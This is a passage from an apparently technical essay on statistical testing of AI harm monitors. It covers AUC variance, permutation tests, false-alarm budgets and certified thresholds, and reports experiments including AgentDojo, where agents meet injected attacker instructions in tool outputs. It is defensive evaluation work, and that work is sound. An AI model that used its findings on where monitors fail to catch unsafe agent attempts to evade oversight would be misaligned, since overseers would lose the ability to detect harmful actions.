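The sample AUC is an average of mn comparisons, each of one harmful case with one benign case. Two comparisons are independent if they have no case in common. If they share a harmful case, they are correlated, because a harmful case with a high score tends to win both. A harmful case with score y beats a random benign case with probability F(y), so the covariance of two such comparisons is Var[F(Y)]. Two comparisons that share a benign case have covariance Var[G(X)] by the same reasoning. With A for the true AUC and continuous scores, adding up all the covariances gives

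Var(sample AUC) = ( A(1 − A) + (m − 1) Var[F(Y)] + (n − 1) Var[G(X)] ) / (mn)

Van Dantzig's article contains the same formula, written for U. In large samples the first term hardly matters, and the variance is approximately

Var[G(X)]/m + Var[F(Y)]/n

If F = G, both F(Y) and G(X) are uniform between 0 and 1, so each has variance 1/12. Putting these variances and A = ½ into the full formula gives (m + n + 1)/(12mn), the square of the classical standard error.

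If the benign scores in Grendár's example are the ones with standard deviation 0.1 and the harmful scores are the ones with standard deviation 3, almost every harmful score is above nearly all the benign scores or below nearly all of them. F(Y) is therefore close to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its variance is close to ¼ instead of 1/12. The benign scores are all near the middle of the harmful ones, so G(X) is always close to ½ and its variance is almost zero. For these two normal distributions, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0156, compared with 0.0155 in the simulation.

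The sample AUC in this example is close to the share of harmful cases that score above zero, so its precision depends almost entirely on the number of harmful cases. With 5,000 benign cases and 50 harmful ones, the actual standard deviation would be about 0.071, while the classical standard error would be 0.041. The actual variance would then be almost three times the classical one, and van Dantzig found that three times is the limit. Harmful examples are often much scarcer than benign ones, so an evaluation of a harm monitor could plausibly come near this limit.

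To use the formula, we have to estimate Var[F(Y)] and Var[G(X)] from the test cases. For a harmful case with score y, F(y) is the share of all benign cases that score below y, and we can estimate it by the share of benign test cases that do. This estimate is called the harmful case's placement. A benign case's placement is the share of harmful test cases that score above it. Each set of placements averages to the sample AUC.

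### The Brunner-Munzel test on the nine scores

Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel published a test of AUC = 0.5 in 2000 that uses these placements. Oku explains that their test is to the Mann-Whitney test what Welch's t-test is to Student's t-test. Welch's test drops Student's assumption that the two groups have the same variance. Oku also notes that a quick way to find a case's placement is to subtract its rank within its own group from its rank among all the cases, which leaves the number of cases from the other group that score below it.

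| Score | Type | Rank among all nine | Rank within its type | Cases of the other type below it | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | benign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | benign | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | harmful | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | benign | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | benign | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | harmful | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | benign | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | harmful | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1.00 |
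| 0.90 | harmful | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |

The rest of the calculation goes as follows.

1. Average the placements. The four harmful ones and the five benign ones both average 0.80, the sample AUC.
2. Find the sample variance of each set. It is 0.08 for the harmful placements and 0.04375 for the benign ones.
3. Divide each variance by its number of cases and add the results: 0.08/4 + 0.04375/5 = 0.02 + 0.00875 = 0.02875. The square root, 0.170, is the standard error.
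4. Divide the distance from 0.5 by the standard error: t = 0.30/0.170 = 1.77.
5. Work out the degrees of freedom, which allow for the uncertainty in the standard error: 0.02875² / (0.02²/3 + 0.00875²/4) = 5.4.
6. Compare t with a t-distribution on 5.4 degrees of freedom. The one-sided p-value is 0.066 and the two-sided one is 0.13.

The classical standard error for the same scores is 0.204, which gives z = 1.47 and a p-value of 0.071 (one-sided) or 0.14 (two-sided). The Brunner-Munzel statistic is larger, but its p-value is only slightly lower because the t-distribution has heavier tails than the normal. The one-sided p-values from both tests are approximate, and both are below the exact one-sided p-value of 0.095 from the permutation test of F = G.

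The four harmful cases account for 70% of the estimated variance, mostly because of the one that scored 0.30. If that case had been missing from the test set, or had scored a little higher, the standard error would have been much smaller. A variance estimate based on four cases is not very reliable, whichever formula produces it.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.80 plus or minus 2.51 standard errors, or 0.37 to 1.23. No AUC can exceed 1, so Oku describes alternatives that stay within bounds. One alternative is to calculate the interval for the logarithm of AUC/(1 − AUC) and convert it back, which gives 0.33 to 0.97. With nine cases, both intervals are too wide to show whether the monitor is poor or excellent.

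If the groups are completely separated, every placement is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so t is undefined. This can easily happen when a good probe is evaluated on a small test set. Oku mentions substituting small positive values for the zero variances as an option. An exact permutation test of F = G needs no such adjustment, because complete separation is just the most extreme of the 126 labellings.

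### The competing variance estimators

Nowak and colleagues compare several estimators of the variance. All become accurate in large samples whether or not F = G, but they can differ noticeably in small ones. The estimator that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 is identical to Brunner and Munzel's. Maja Pohar Perme and Damjan Manevski (2019) substituted estimates into the full variance formula, including the A(1 − A) term. Donald Bamber's 1975 estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average at any sample size.

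| Estimator | Variance for the nine scores | Standard error | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (assumes F = G) | 0.0417 | 0.204 | 1.47 |
| Perme and Manevski | 0.0306 | 0.175 | 1.72 |
| DeLong; Brunner and Munzel | 0.0288 | 0.170 | 1.77 |
| Bamber; Grendár | 0.0233 | 0.153 | 1.96 |

Grendár presents an "exact unbiased" estimator as a theorem and makes it the default in the wmwAUC package. It is Bamber's estimator in different notation. Grendár combines the variances of the two sets of placements with the variance of all mn comparison results. Writing each variance as the mean square minus the square of the sample AUC gives Bamber's formula, with or without tied scores. Oku bases a newer procedure, the C² test, on a third version of the estimator.

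Grendár's calculations also show why the Brunner-Munzel estimate tends to be too high. The result of each comparison is the sum of the AUC, an effect of the harmful case, an effect of the benign case, and a remainder specific to the pair. If the remainder has variance R, it contributes R/(mn) to the true variance of the sample AUC. But each placement averages over a limited number of cases from the other group, so both sets of placements contain some of this remainder. The Brunner-Munzel estimate therefore includes R/(mn) twice, on average, and Bamber's formula removes the extra one. When F = G, the excess is 1/(m + n + 1) of the true variance, which is 10% with nine cases in total but only 0.1% with 500 cases in each group, so the choice of estimator hardly matters in a large evaluation.

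Nowak and colleagues call the unbiased variance estimator "somewhat ill-advised" because, in their simulations, tests using it tended to reject a true null slightly too often. With 15 cases in each group and F = G, the rejection rate was 5.7%, compared with 5.0% for Perme and Manevski's estimator. A likely reason is that the test divides by the standard error, so an underestimate raises the statistic by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. A variance estimator that is right on average can therefore still cause too many rejections, and some upward bias can compensate.

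The p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom. Nowak and colleagues got their best results by combining Perme and Manevski's estimator with degrees of freedom calculated as if each group had two fewer cases. They say this choice lacks a sound theoretical justification and recommend it mainly for groups of at least 15. For the nine scores, it gives only 1.7 degrees of freedom and a one-sided p-value of about 0.12, nearly twice the Brunner-Munzel p-value.

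A second method in Grendár's package has the opposite problem. It measures the spread of the placements around the null value of 0.5 instead of around their own average, so a high AUC inflates the estimated variance. With five benign and four harmful cases, even complete separation would give a statistic of only 1.49, too low to reject at the 5% level. In some of Grendár's small-sample simulations, its power fell to zero, which is why the unbiased estimator became the default.

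### Shuffling a studentized statistic

With few cases, a studentized permutation test can be used instead of the t-distribution. It shuffles the labels repeatedly and recomputes the whole statistic each time, including its standard error. "Studentized" means that the statistic is divided by a standard error that remains valid when the distributions differ. Karin Neubert and Brunner proposed this version of the Brunner-Munzel test in 2007. The wmwAUC package uses a test of this type by default when there are fewer than 20 cases in total.

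For the nine scores, t is at least as high as the observed 1.77 in 10 of the 126 labellings, counting t as infinite under complete separation, so the one-sided p-value is 10/126, or 0.079. The test based on U alone counted 12 labellings. The two extra ones put the harmful cases in ranks 2, 7, 8 and 9 or in ranks 5, 6, 7 and 8. They have the same U as the observed labelling, 16, but their standard errors are at least 0.20, so their t-values are 1.5 or lower. Because studentizing separates labellings that have the same U, the test can also come closer to its nominal size. At the 5% level, the one-sided studentized test rejects in 6 of the 126 labellings, or 4.8%, while the test based on U rejects in 4.

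Like any other permutation test, this one is exact if F = G. When F and G differ but the AUC is 0.5, Chung and Romano explain that shuffling mixes the two groups, so each shuffled group behaves almost like a sample from the pooled cases. The shuffled data therefore resemble data for which F = G. In Grendár's example, the shuffled AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.0129 and the real ones about 0.0156, so a cutoff taken from the shuffled AUCs is too close to 0.5. More shuffles or more cases won't correct this.

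Dividing by the standard error puts the results from shuffled and real data on the same scale. In large samples, the studentized statistic is approximately standard normal for shuffled data, and also for real data if the AUC is 0.5, so the cutoff from the shuffles is approximately right. Pauly, Asendorf and Konietschke proved this for the Brunner-Munzel statistic in *Permutation-based inference for the AUC* (2016), which supplied the theory missing from Neubert and Brunner's proposal. Their proof also covers AUCs other than 0.5, so the shuffles can also be used to calculate confidence intervals. Chung and Romano note in *Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* (2016) that the studentized statistic still depends only on ranks, so its critical values can be tabulated in advance.

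This largely reconciles the two views and loses very little power when samples are large. But the approximate guarantee for AUC = 0.5 is weakest in small samples, where the exact guarantee for F = G is most valuable. For example, if four harmful cases happen to have similar scores, shuffling cannot show that harmful scores in general vary widely.

The test also doesn't suit someone who wants to detect any difference between the distributions. When the AUC is 0.5, a well-calibrated test of the AUC rejects only 5% of the time, no matter how much the spreads differ, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would be a better choice.

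In some comparisons, the null hypothesis of equal distributions is too implausible to be of interest. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) considers whether a model has the same AUC for two groups of users, which for a harm monitor might be people writing in English and people writing in Hindi. Shuffling users between the groups gives an exact test only if the groups have the same joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The groups may differ in subject matter or in the proportion of harmful requests, and the test could reject for that reason even if the monitor works equally well for both. The paper found that open-source fairness software used such tests for purposes where they are not valid. Its solution is again to divide by a standard error, here that of the difference between the two AUCs.

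### One-sided and two-sided claims

*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller and colleagues, 2024) quotes the statistician John Tukey, who argued that the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place", so it is foolish to test whether they differ at all. He thought researchers should first find out whether they can tell the direction of the difference. His objection applies to F = G, because harmful and benign requests differ in so many ways that their scores almost certainly don't have identical distributions. It also applies to AUC = 0.5, because the AUC is unlikely to be exactly 0.5. Tukey's argument therefore supports making a claim about direction more than it supports choosing one null over the other.

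To claim that a monitor detects harm is to claim that its AUC is above 0.5, so the null hypothesis is that the AUC is 0.5 or less. An AUC significantly below 0.5 would be a reason to look for swapped labels or a flaw in the training data, but it would not support the claim. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects only when the sample AUC is far enough above 0.5. In large samples, the one-sided Brunner-Munzel test rejects about 5% of the time when the true AUC is exactly 0.5 and less often when it is lower, so it controls the error rate for the whole null hypothesis. The one-sided Mann-Whitney test does not guarantee this in general when the distributions cross.

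Researchers have to choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the results. For a trained probe, training already determines that higher scores mean more suspected harm. A researcher who examines a single activation inside a language model without knowing whether harmful text raises or lowers it needs a two-sided test. Choosing the favourable side afterwards and reporting a one-sided p-value would double the false positive rate.

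A two-sided test can also support a claim about direction. DiCiccio and colleagues note that, with a studentized statistic, the chance of declaring the wrong direction is at most half the significance level. If a developer runs a two-sided 5% test and announces that the monitor detects harm only if the AUC is significantly above 0.5, the chance of a false announcement is at most about 2.5%, compared with 5% for a one-sided 5% test. The nine scores give a one-sided p-value of 0.079 and a two-sided p-value of 0.16, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

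A safety monitor can have an AUC above 0.5 and still be too weak to be useful. The general variance formula also works for other values, so a developer can test whether the AUC exceeds a useful minimum. If that minimum is 0.7, the statistic for the nine scores is (0.80 − 0.70)/0.170 = 0.59, so a monitor with a true AUC of 0.7 could easily produce this result by chance. The test of equal distributions can't be adapted this way, because two equal distributions always have an AUC of 0.5.

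## The case for testing detection at the alarm threshold instead

A monitor raises alarms at one threshold, and its operator can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, since each may block a legitimate request or take a reviewer's time. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed Google's deployment of probes on Gemini, chose each threshold on validation data by minimizing a weighted sum of false-alarm and miss rates, with the largest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that an operator "does not deploy an AUROC" but a score with a threshold. On this view, rejecting equal score distributions (F = G) or AUC = 0.5 doesn't show how well the monitor detects harmful cases at a threshold the operator can use.

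Even a high AUC guarantees very little about detection at a particular threshold. Suppose 5% of benign cases score above every harmful case, and the other 95% score below every harmful case. The AUC is 0.95, yet a monitor with an FPR below 5% catches nothing. Suppose another score ranks half of the harmful cases above every benign case, while the other half have the same score distribution as the benign cases. Its AUC is only 0.75, but it can catch half of the harmful cases with no false alarms.

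Privacy researchers met this problem in work on membership inference, where an attacker guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple attack that was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of examples, but its TPR was no better than chance at every FPR below 20%. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks that both have an AUC of about 0.81, one of which fails at low FPRs. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, and *LeakBoost* (2026) describes this as the field's convention.

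### Three claims about the threshold

The weakest claim is that the TPR exceeds the FPR at a threshold t chosen in advance, so the null hypothesis is TPR(t) ≤ FPR(t). In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.50 flags three of the four harmful cases and one of the five benign ones. At least three of the four flagged cases are harmful in 21 of the 126 labellings, so Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. This p-value would not be valid if the analyst had picked 0.50 by searching for the threshold with the widest gap between TPR and FPR.

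At a single threshold, the dispute between the equality null and the AUC null disappears. The monitor's output is now just a yes or a no, and the AUC of that output is

½ + (TPR − FPR)/2

The AUC of a monitor's yes-or-no flags equals 0.5 only if it flags harmful and benign cases at the same rate, in which case the flags have the same distribution in both groups. But a monitor that flags 2% of harmful cases and 1% of benign ones also has an AUC above 0.5, and few operators would want it.

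A more useful claim is that the TPR reaches a required level while the FPR stays under a cap, for example a TPR of at least 80% with an FPR of at most 5%. Medical researchers have long had a similar standard. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* (Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner, 2007) advises that early trials of a screening marker should test for the lowest sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) that would justify further development. The overall null hypothesis is that the monitor misses at least one of its two targets. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the analyst can test each target at the 5% level and make the claim only if both tests reject their null hypotheses. The chance of a false claim is then at most 5%, with no correction for testing twice.

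Fixing the threshold is different from fixing the FPR. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, illustrate this with data on 141 patients who had a brain haemorrhage. At a threshold of 4.5 on a neurological scale, the 95% confidence intervals were 1.1% to 11.0% for the FPR and 26% to 54% for the TPR. When they held the FPR at 10% and let the threshold vary, the interval for the TPR was 33% to 69%. The first two intervals describe a rule that a hospital could apply as it stands, while the third describes the ROC curve at an FPR of 10%.

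The remaining option is the partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to some maximum FPR. If the maximum is 10%, a useless score has a partial AUC of 0.5% and a perfect one has 10%. For a maximum of c, the value under chance is c²/2. These figures are awkward to compare across ranges, so Robin and colleagues' software can rescale them:

½ × (1 + (partial AUC − chance value) / (perfect value − chance value))

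This gives 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the range. In the example with nine scores, the TPR is 0.50 for FPRs from 0 to 0.20. The partial AUC is therefore 0.10, compared with 0.02 for chance and 0.20 for a perfect score, and the rescaled value is 0.72. A partial AUC at its chance value is ambiguous in the same way as an AUC of 0.5, because the curve may cross the diagonal within the range.

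Tang, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data*, treat the AUC, the partial AUC and the TPR at a fixed FPR as weighted averages of the TPR. Weighting every FPR equally gives the AUC, equal weighting over a low range gives the partial AUC divided by the width of that range, and putting all the weight on one FPR gives the TPR at that FPR. Choosing among them means choosing which false alarm rates matter. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* describes a variant that counts only the area where the FPR is below a set maximum and the TPR is above a set minimum.

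### False alarms per score and per task

A budget of 5% also needs a unit. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, may give its monitor many chances to raise an alarm before the task is done. Suppose a harmless task produces ten scores, each with an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold. The probability that at least one crosses is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

so the monitor would interrupt 40% of harmless tasks. With five scores per task the rate is 23%, and with twenty it is 64%. To keep the rate per task at 5% over ten independent scores, the rate per score would have to be about 0.5%.

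Scores from one task are usually related, which lowers the false positive rate (FPR) per task. If all ten scores always crossed the threshold together, the FPR per task would stay at 5%, and if no two ever crossed together, it would be 50%. Gao uses these limits to show that the FPR per score doesn't determine the FPR per task, however many scores the researcher collects. An AUC computed over individual scores doesn't determine it either.

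The remedy is to take each task's highest score and set the threshold on those maxima. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a false alarm whenever any step of a safe output crosses the threshold. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts false alarms per agent run. Gao adds that a user's task may involve several runs, for example if the agent retries after a failure, so even the run can be too small a unit. The right unit depends on what the operator has to review or interrupt.

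### How many benign cases a threshold needs

If the threshold is set to flag 5% of a benign calibration sample, the true false positive rate (FPR) can still exceed 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this procedure on 1,000 datasets, and the true FPR was below 5% only about half the time. The sample's top 5% may start at a slightly higher or lower score than the population's, and the procedure doesn't account for this difference.

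Gao's certificate allows for it by using a more cautious threshold. Take the highest score among m independent benign cases as the threshold, and raise an alarm only for scores strictly above it. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all benign cases exceed. The true FPR can be above 5% only if the threshold is below q, which requires all m calibration scores to be below q. Each one is below q with probability 0.95, so the chance of this is 0.95 to the power m. For 95% confidence, it must be at most 0.05:

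0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The certificate needs at least 59 cases for an FPR of 5% and 299 for an FPR of 1%. Tied scores make the bound more cautious, because a score equal to the threshold doesn't raise an alarm. Tong and colleagues had already derived the same minimum for classifiers in general.

Schirmer and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, which keeps the FPR within budget on average over possible calibration samples. If k of n benign calibration cases cross the threshold, their rule requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) to be no greater than the budget. A 5% budget therefore requires at least 19 benign calibration cases, even if none of them cross the threshold.

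| False alarm budget | Benign units for control on average | Benign units for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With 19 cases, the average FPR is 5%, but there is a 38% chance that the threshold in use has a higher FPR (0.95¹⁹ = 0.38). Huang and colleagues' nominal budget of 10% is likewise guaranteed only on average. An operator who will calibrate one monitor and run it for months has good reason to prefer the stronger guarantee, which covers the specific threshold in use.

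A larger calibration sample allows a lower threshold. With 100 benign cases, the threshold can be the second-highest score. Its true FPR is above 5% only if at most one of the 100 scores exceeds q, which has a probability of 3.7%. For the third-highest score, the probability is 12%, which is too high. The second-highest score has an average FPR of only about 2%, so a certified monitor usually raises fewer false alarms than allowed and misses some harmful cases that it could have caught.

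The certificate applies only if the calibration units are independent and the benign cases in deployment come from the same distribution as those used for calibration. It also doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any harmful cases. Establishing a TPR above 80% at the 5% level takes at least 14 harmful test cases, and with exactly 14 the monitor must catch them all (0.8¹⁴ = 0.044).

### Gao's four settings

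Gao applied these ideas to four datasets, fixing each threshold before scoring the test cases. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor flags high-stakes requests. In LASR, the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an AI agent works on tasks in which a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent working in a browser will fail.

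Gao compared monitors that used only the visible text, only activations, or both. The table gives each monitor's FPR and TPR on the test cases.

| Setting | Monitor | AUC | 5% budget: FPR / TPR | 10% budget: FPR / TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.7% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| Models Under Pressure | both | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| LASR | text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
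| LASR | both | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo | activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo | activations, averaged | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, adding them to the text monitor raised the TPR by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 on LASR, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Neither combined monitor reached the 80% TPR that Gao had set in advance as the project's own requirement, partly because the thresholds were cautious. Models Under Pressure had only 69 benign calibration cases, so the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest of their scores, and the monitor's FPR was only 0.7%. In LASR,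 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, but on the other 762 the combined monitor still had a TPR of 71% at the 5% budget.

The most striking result came from AgentDojo, where the agent attempted each case ten times. Gao used the highest score among a case's safe attempts as its benign score and the highest among its unsafe attempts as its harmful score. Of the 82 cases with usable scores, 75 had a safe attempt and 38 had an unsafe one, so 31 had both. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole text had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the 5% budget. An exact 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from 0 to 9%, so bad luck can't explain the result.

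However, the AUC of 0.92 compares single attempts, while the count of 0 out of 38 compares whole cases. Taking the maximum score over several safe attempts raises the benign scores, which raises the threshold. The difference between the two results therefore comes partly from using one threshold and partly from changing the unit. The last-token monitor allows a fairer comparison because its AUC of 0.80 is also per case. It caught 2 of the 38. The choice of unit also made a large difference when Gao repeated the analysis with only the first attempt at each case, which left 14 unsafe cases. The text monitor's TPR at the 5% budget rose from 5% to 36%.

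At the 10% budget, the last-token monitor raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases (18.7%), despite using a certified threshold. Gao calculates that the probability of this many false alarms would be only 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. They evidently did not, even though the agent and the monitor had not changed. An average can also hide differences between groups of tasks. Both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% budget came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where its FPR was 14%.

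The test on ST-WebAgentBench failed at an earlier stage. It produced 2,237 scores, but the calibration data had only 23 independent benign task templates, and even a 10% false-positive budget needs 29. Gao therefore set no threshold and recorded that the monitor had abstained, because reporting an FPR of zero for a monitor that can't raise alarms would be misleading.

In an exploratory analysis on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to maximize the partial AUC up to an FPR of 10% instead of the usual objective. The full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose between the two monitors by AUC would have picked the worse one for that budget. The result is stronger evidence that this can happen than that training on partial AUC reliably helps, because Gao had already seen the test results and a separate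 version designed for the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The study has other limits, most of which Gao points out. The analyses of the first two datasets were retrospective, and the other two datasets each fell short of a minimum number of test cases that Gao had set beforehand (AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases instead of 40). Both agent experiments used one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. The four settings are not a random sample of monitoring problems, so they can't show how often detection is poor despite a high AUC. Gao also didn't measure the consequences of false alarms.

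### What defenders of the AUC can reply

The AUC has the advantage of not requiring anyone to choose a threshold. A researcher who publishes a probe can't know what FPR every operator can tolerate, and a result at an FPR of 1% may not help someone who can tolerate only 0.1%. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for mistaken tool calls, also recommends the AUC for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how common the mistakes are, but the TPR and FPR don't depend on that either.

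A free choice of threshold or range also lets researchers pick the one that suits them. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* recounts Donna McClish's comparison of two ROC curves for medical scans, which differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10%, although their partial AUCs from 0 to 10% did not. The defender's point is a good argument for fixing the FPR before the test. But in making it, the defender concedes that the AUC leaves each operator to find out separately how the monitor performs at the relevant threshold. Publishing the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, as Carlini and colleagues advise, would serve operators better.

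The AUC also uses all the data, which makes it steadier in small samples. With 500 benign cases, the TPR at an FPR of 1% depends on the fifth- or sixth-highest benign score. Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with equal variance, and the harmful mean is half a standard deviation higher. With 50 cases of each kind, a one-sided Mann-Whitney test at the 5% level detects the difference about three-quarters of the time. Comparing the shares of cases flagged at a threshold with an FPR of 5% detects it less than half the time. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial AUCs may also lack power and may depend strongly on the range chosen.

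A possible compromise is the area under the ROC curve with the FPR on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) uses this as its default measure because it emphasizes low FPRs and closely tracked the TPR at an FPR of 1% in its experiments. The measure still requires many benign cases, since 500 are too few to measure performance at an FPR of 0.1%.

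A test at the alarm threshold can have more power than one that uses all the scores. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.5005, and a one-sided Mann-Whitney test would need about four million examples of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 5,000 of each, the attack would identify about five members and no non-members. If it identified exactly five, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.03.

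The AUC is precise partly because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Inferring detection at a low FPR from it requires an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve. If harmful and benign scores were normal with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.92 would imply a TPR of about 64% at an FPR of 5%, but Gao's AgentDojo monitor shows how far off such an estimate could be, at least when the unit changes as well.

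Finally, some researchers only want to know whether a language model's activations contain any information about harm, and don't plan to build a monitor. Gao accepts good ranking on held-out cases as evidence that they do, and requires a certified threshold only for claims about alarms. Someone who defends AUC on these grounds gives up any claim that the probe is ready for use. They also lose a reason to prefer AUC = 0.5 to F = G as the null, because a signal exists whenever the two score distributions differ, even if the AUC is 0.5.

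## What an AUC of 0.5 means when the score distributions cross

Suppose four benign cases score 4, 5, 6 and 7, and four harmful cases score 1, 2, 9 and 10. The harmful cases at 9 and 10 score higher than all four benign cases, and those at 1 and 2 score higher than none. The harmful case therefore has the higher score in 8 of the 16 harmful-benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. But a monitor that flags every score above 8 catches half of the harmful cases with no false alarms.

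Swapping the labels leaves the AUC at 0.5, because each harmful case, now at 4, 5, 6 or 7, outscores two of the four benign cases. The threshold of 8 now flags half of the benign cases and none of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch every harmful case, but the FPR would still be 50%. Few operators could use this monitor to raise alarms, although it might help them clear cases, since every case that scores below 3 is benign.

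The first monitor's ROC curve goes up the left edge to a TPR of 0.5, straight across, and then up the right edge. The second monitor's curve goes along the bottom to an FPR of 0.5, straight up, and then along the top. Half of the square lies under each. For any ROC curve,

AUC = ½ + (area between the curve and the diagonal where the curve is above it) − (area between them where the curve is below it)

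so an AUC of 0.5 means that the two areas are equal. They may both be zero, as they are when F = G, or they may cancel out. An operator with a false alarm budget of 1% uses only the leftmost hundredth of the graph, and the AUC doesn't show whether the curve is above or below the diagonal there.

### Normal scores with unequal spreads

The same thing can happen in whole populations, not just in a sample of eight cases. The standard example is the binormal model, in which both groups have normally distributed scores. Its AUC, given earlier as Φ( (μ_Y − μ_X) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²) ), is the probability that the normal variable Y − X is positive.

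For the ROC curve, start from an FPR of p and find the threshold that gives it. A share p of benign scores exceeds t = μ_X − σ_X Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the threshold for an FPR of 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. The TPR is the probability that a harmful score exceeds t, which is Φ((μ_Y − t)/σ_Y). Substituting for t gives

TPR = Φ( d + r Φ⁻¹(p) ), with d = (μ_Y − μ_X)/σ_Y and r = σ_X/σ_Y

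Gneiting and Vogel give the same formula. Dowd and colleagues point out that, in this model, the AUC null is d = 0, while the equality null also requires r = 1.

At an FPR of 1%, the TPR is Φ(d − 2.33r), so a change in r, the ratio of the spreads, affects the TPR more than twice as much as an equal change in d. The table compares five monitors.

| Monitor | Benign mean and SD | Harmful mean and SD | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
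|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | 0 and 3 | 0.50 | 22% | 29% |
| B | 0 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | about 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.68 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03% |
| D | 0 and 1 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.68 | 39% | 48% |
| E | 0 and 1 | 0.67 and 1 | 0.68 | 5% | 17% |

Monitors A and B have the same AUC, but at an FPR of 1%, A catches more than a fifth of the harmful cases, while B catches one or two in a trillion. Monitor C has a higher AUC, which counts as "moderate" on Gneiting and Vogel's verbal scale, yet at the same FPR it catches only about one harmful case in 50 million. A developer who chose between A and C by AUC would therefore pick C, even though A catches far more harmful cases at this FPR.

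The curve crosses the diagonal where the TPR equals the FPR, so d + rz = z, with z = Φ⁻¹(p), which gives z = d/(1 − r). For monitor C, z is −0.75, which corresponds to an FPR of 23%. At every lower FPR, C flags a larger share of the benign cases than of the harmful ones. The equation has exactly one solution unless r = 1, so any two normal distributions with unequal spreads cross. *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) states the same fact in terms of dominance, that one normal distribution can dominate another only if their standard deviations are equal.

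It isn't always a problem when the ROC curve crosses the diagonal. One of their examples compares a distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 to another with mean 116 and standard deviation 20. If the first were benign scores and the second harmful scores, the curve would cross the diagonal at an FPR of about 95%, and nobody would operate a monitor there.

### Scores in the wrong order

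Monitor A fails to rank cases by how strongly their scores indicate harm. The likelihood ratio, the density of a score among harmful cases divided by its density among benign ones, is

⅓ exp(4x²/9)

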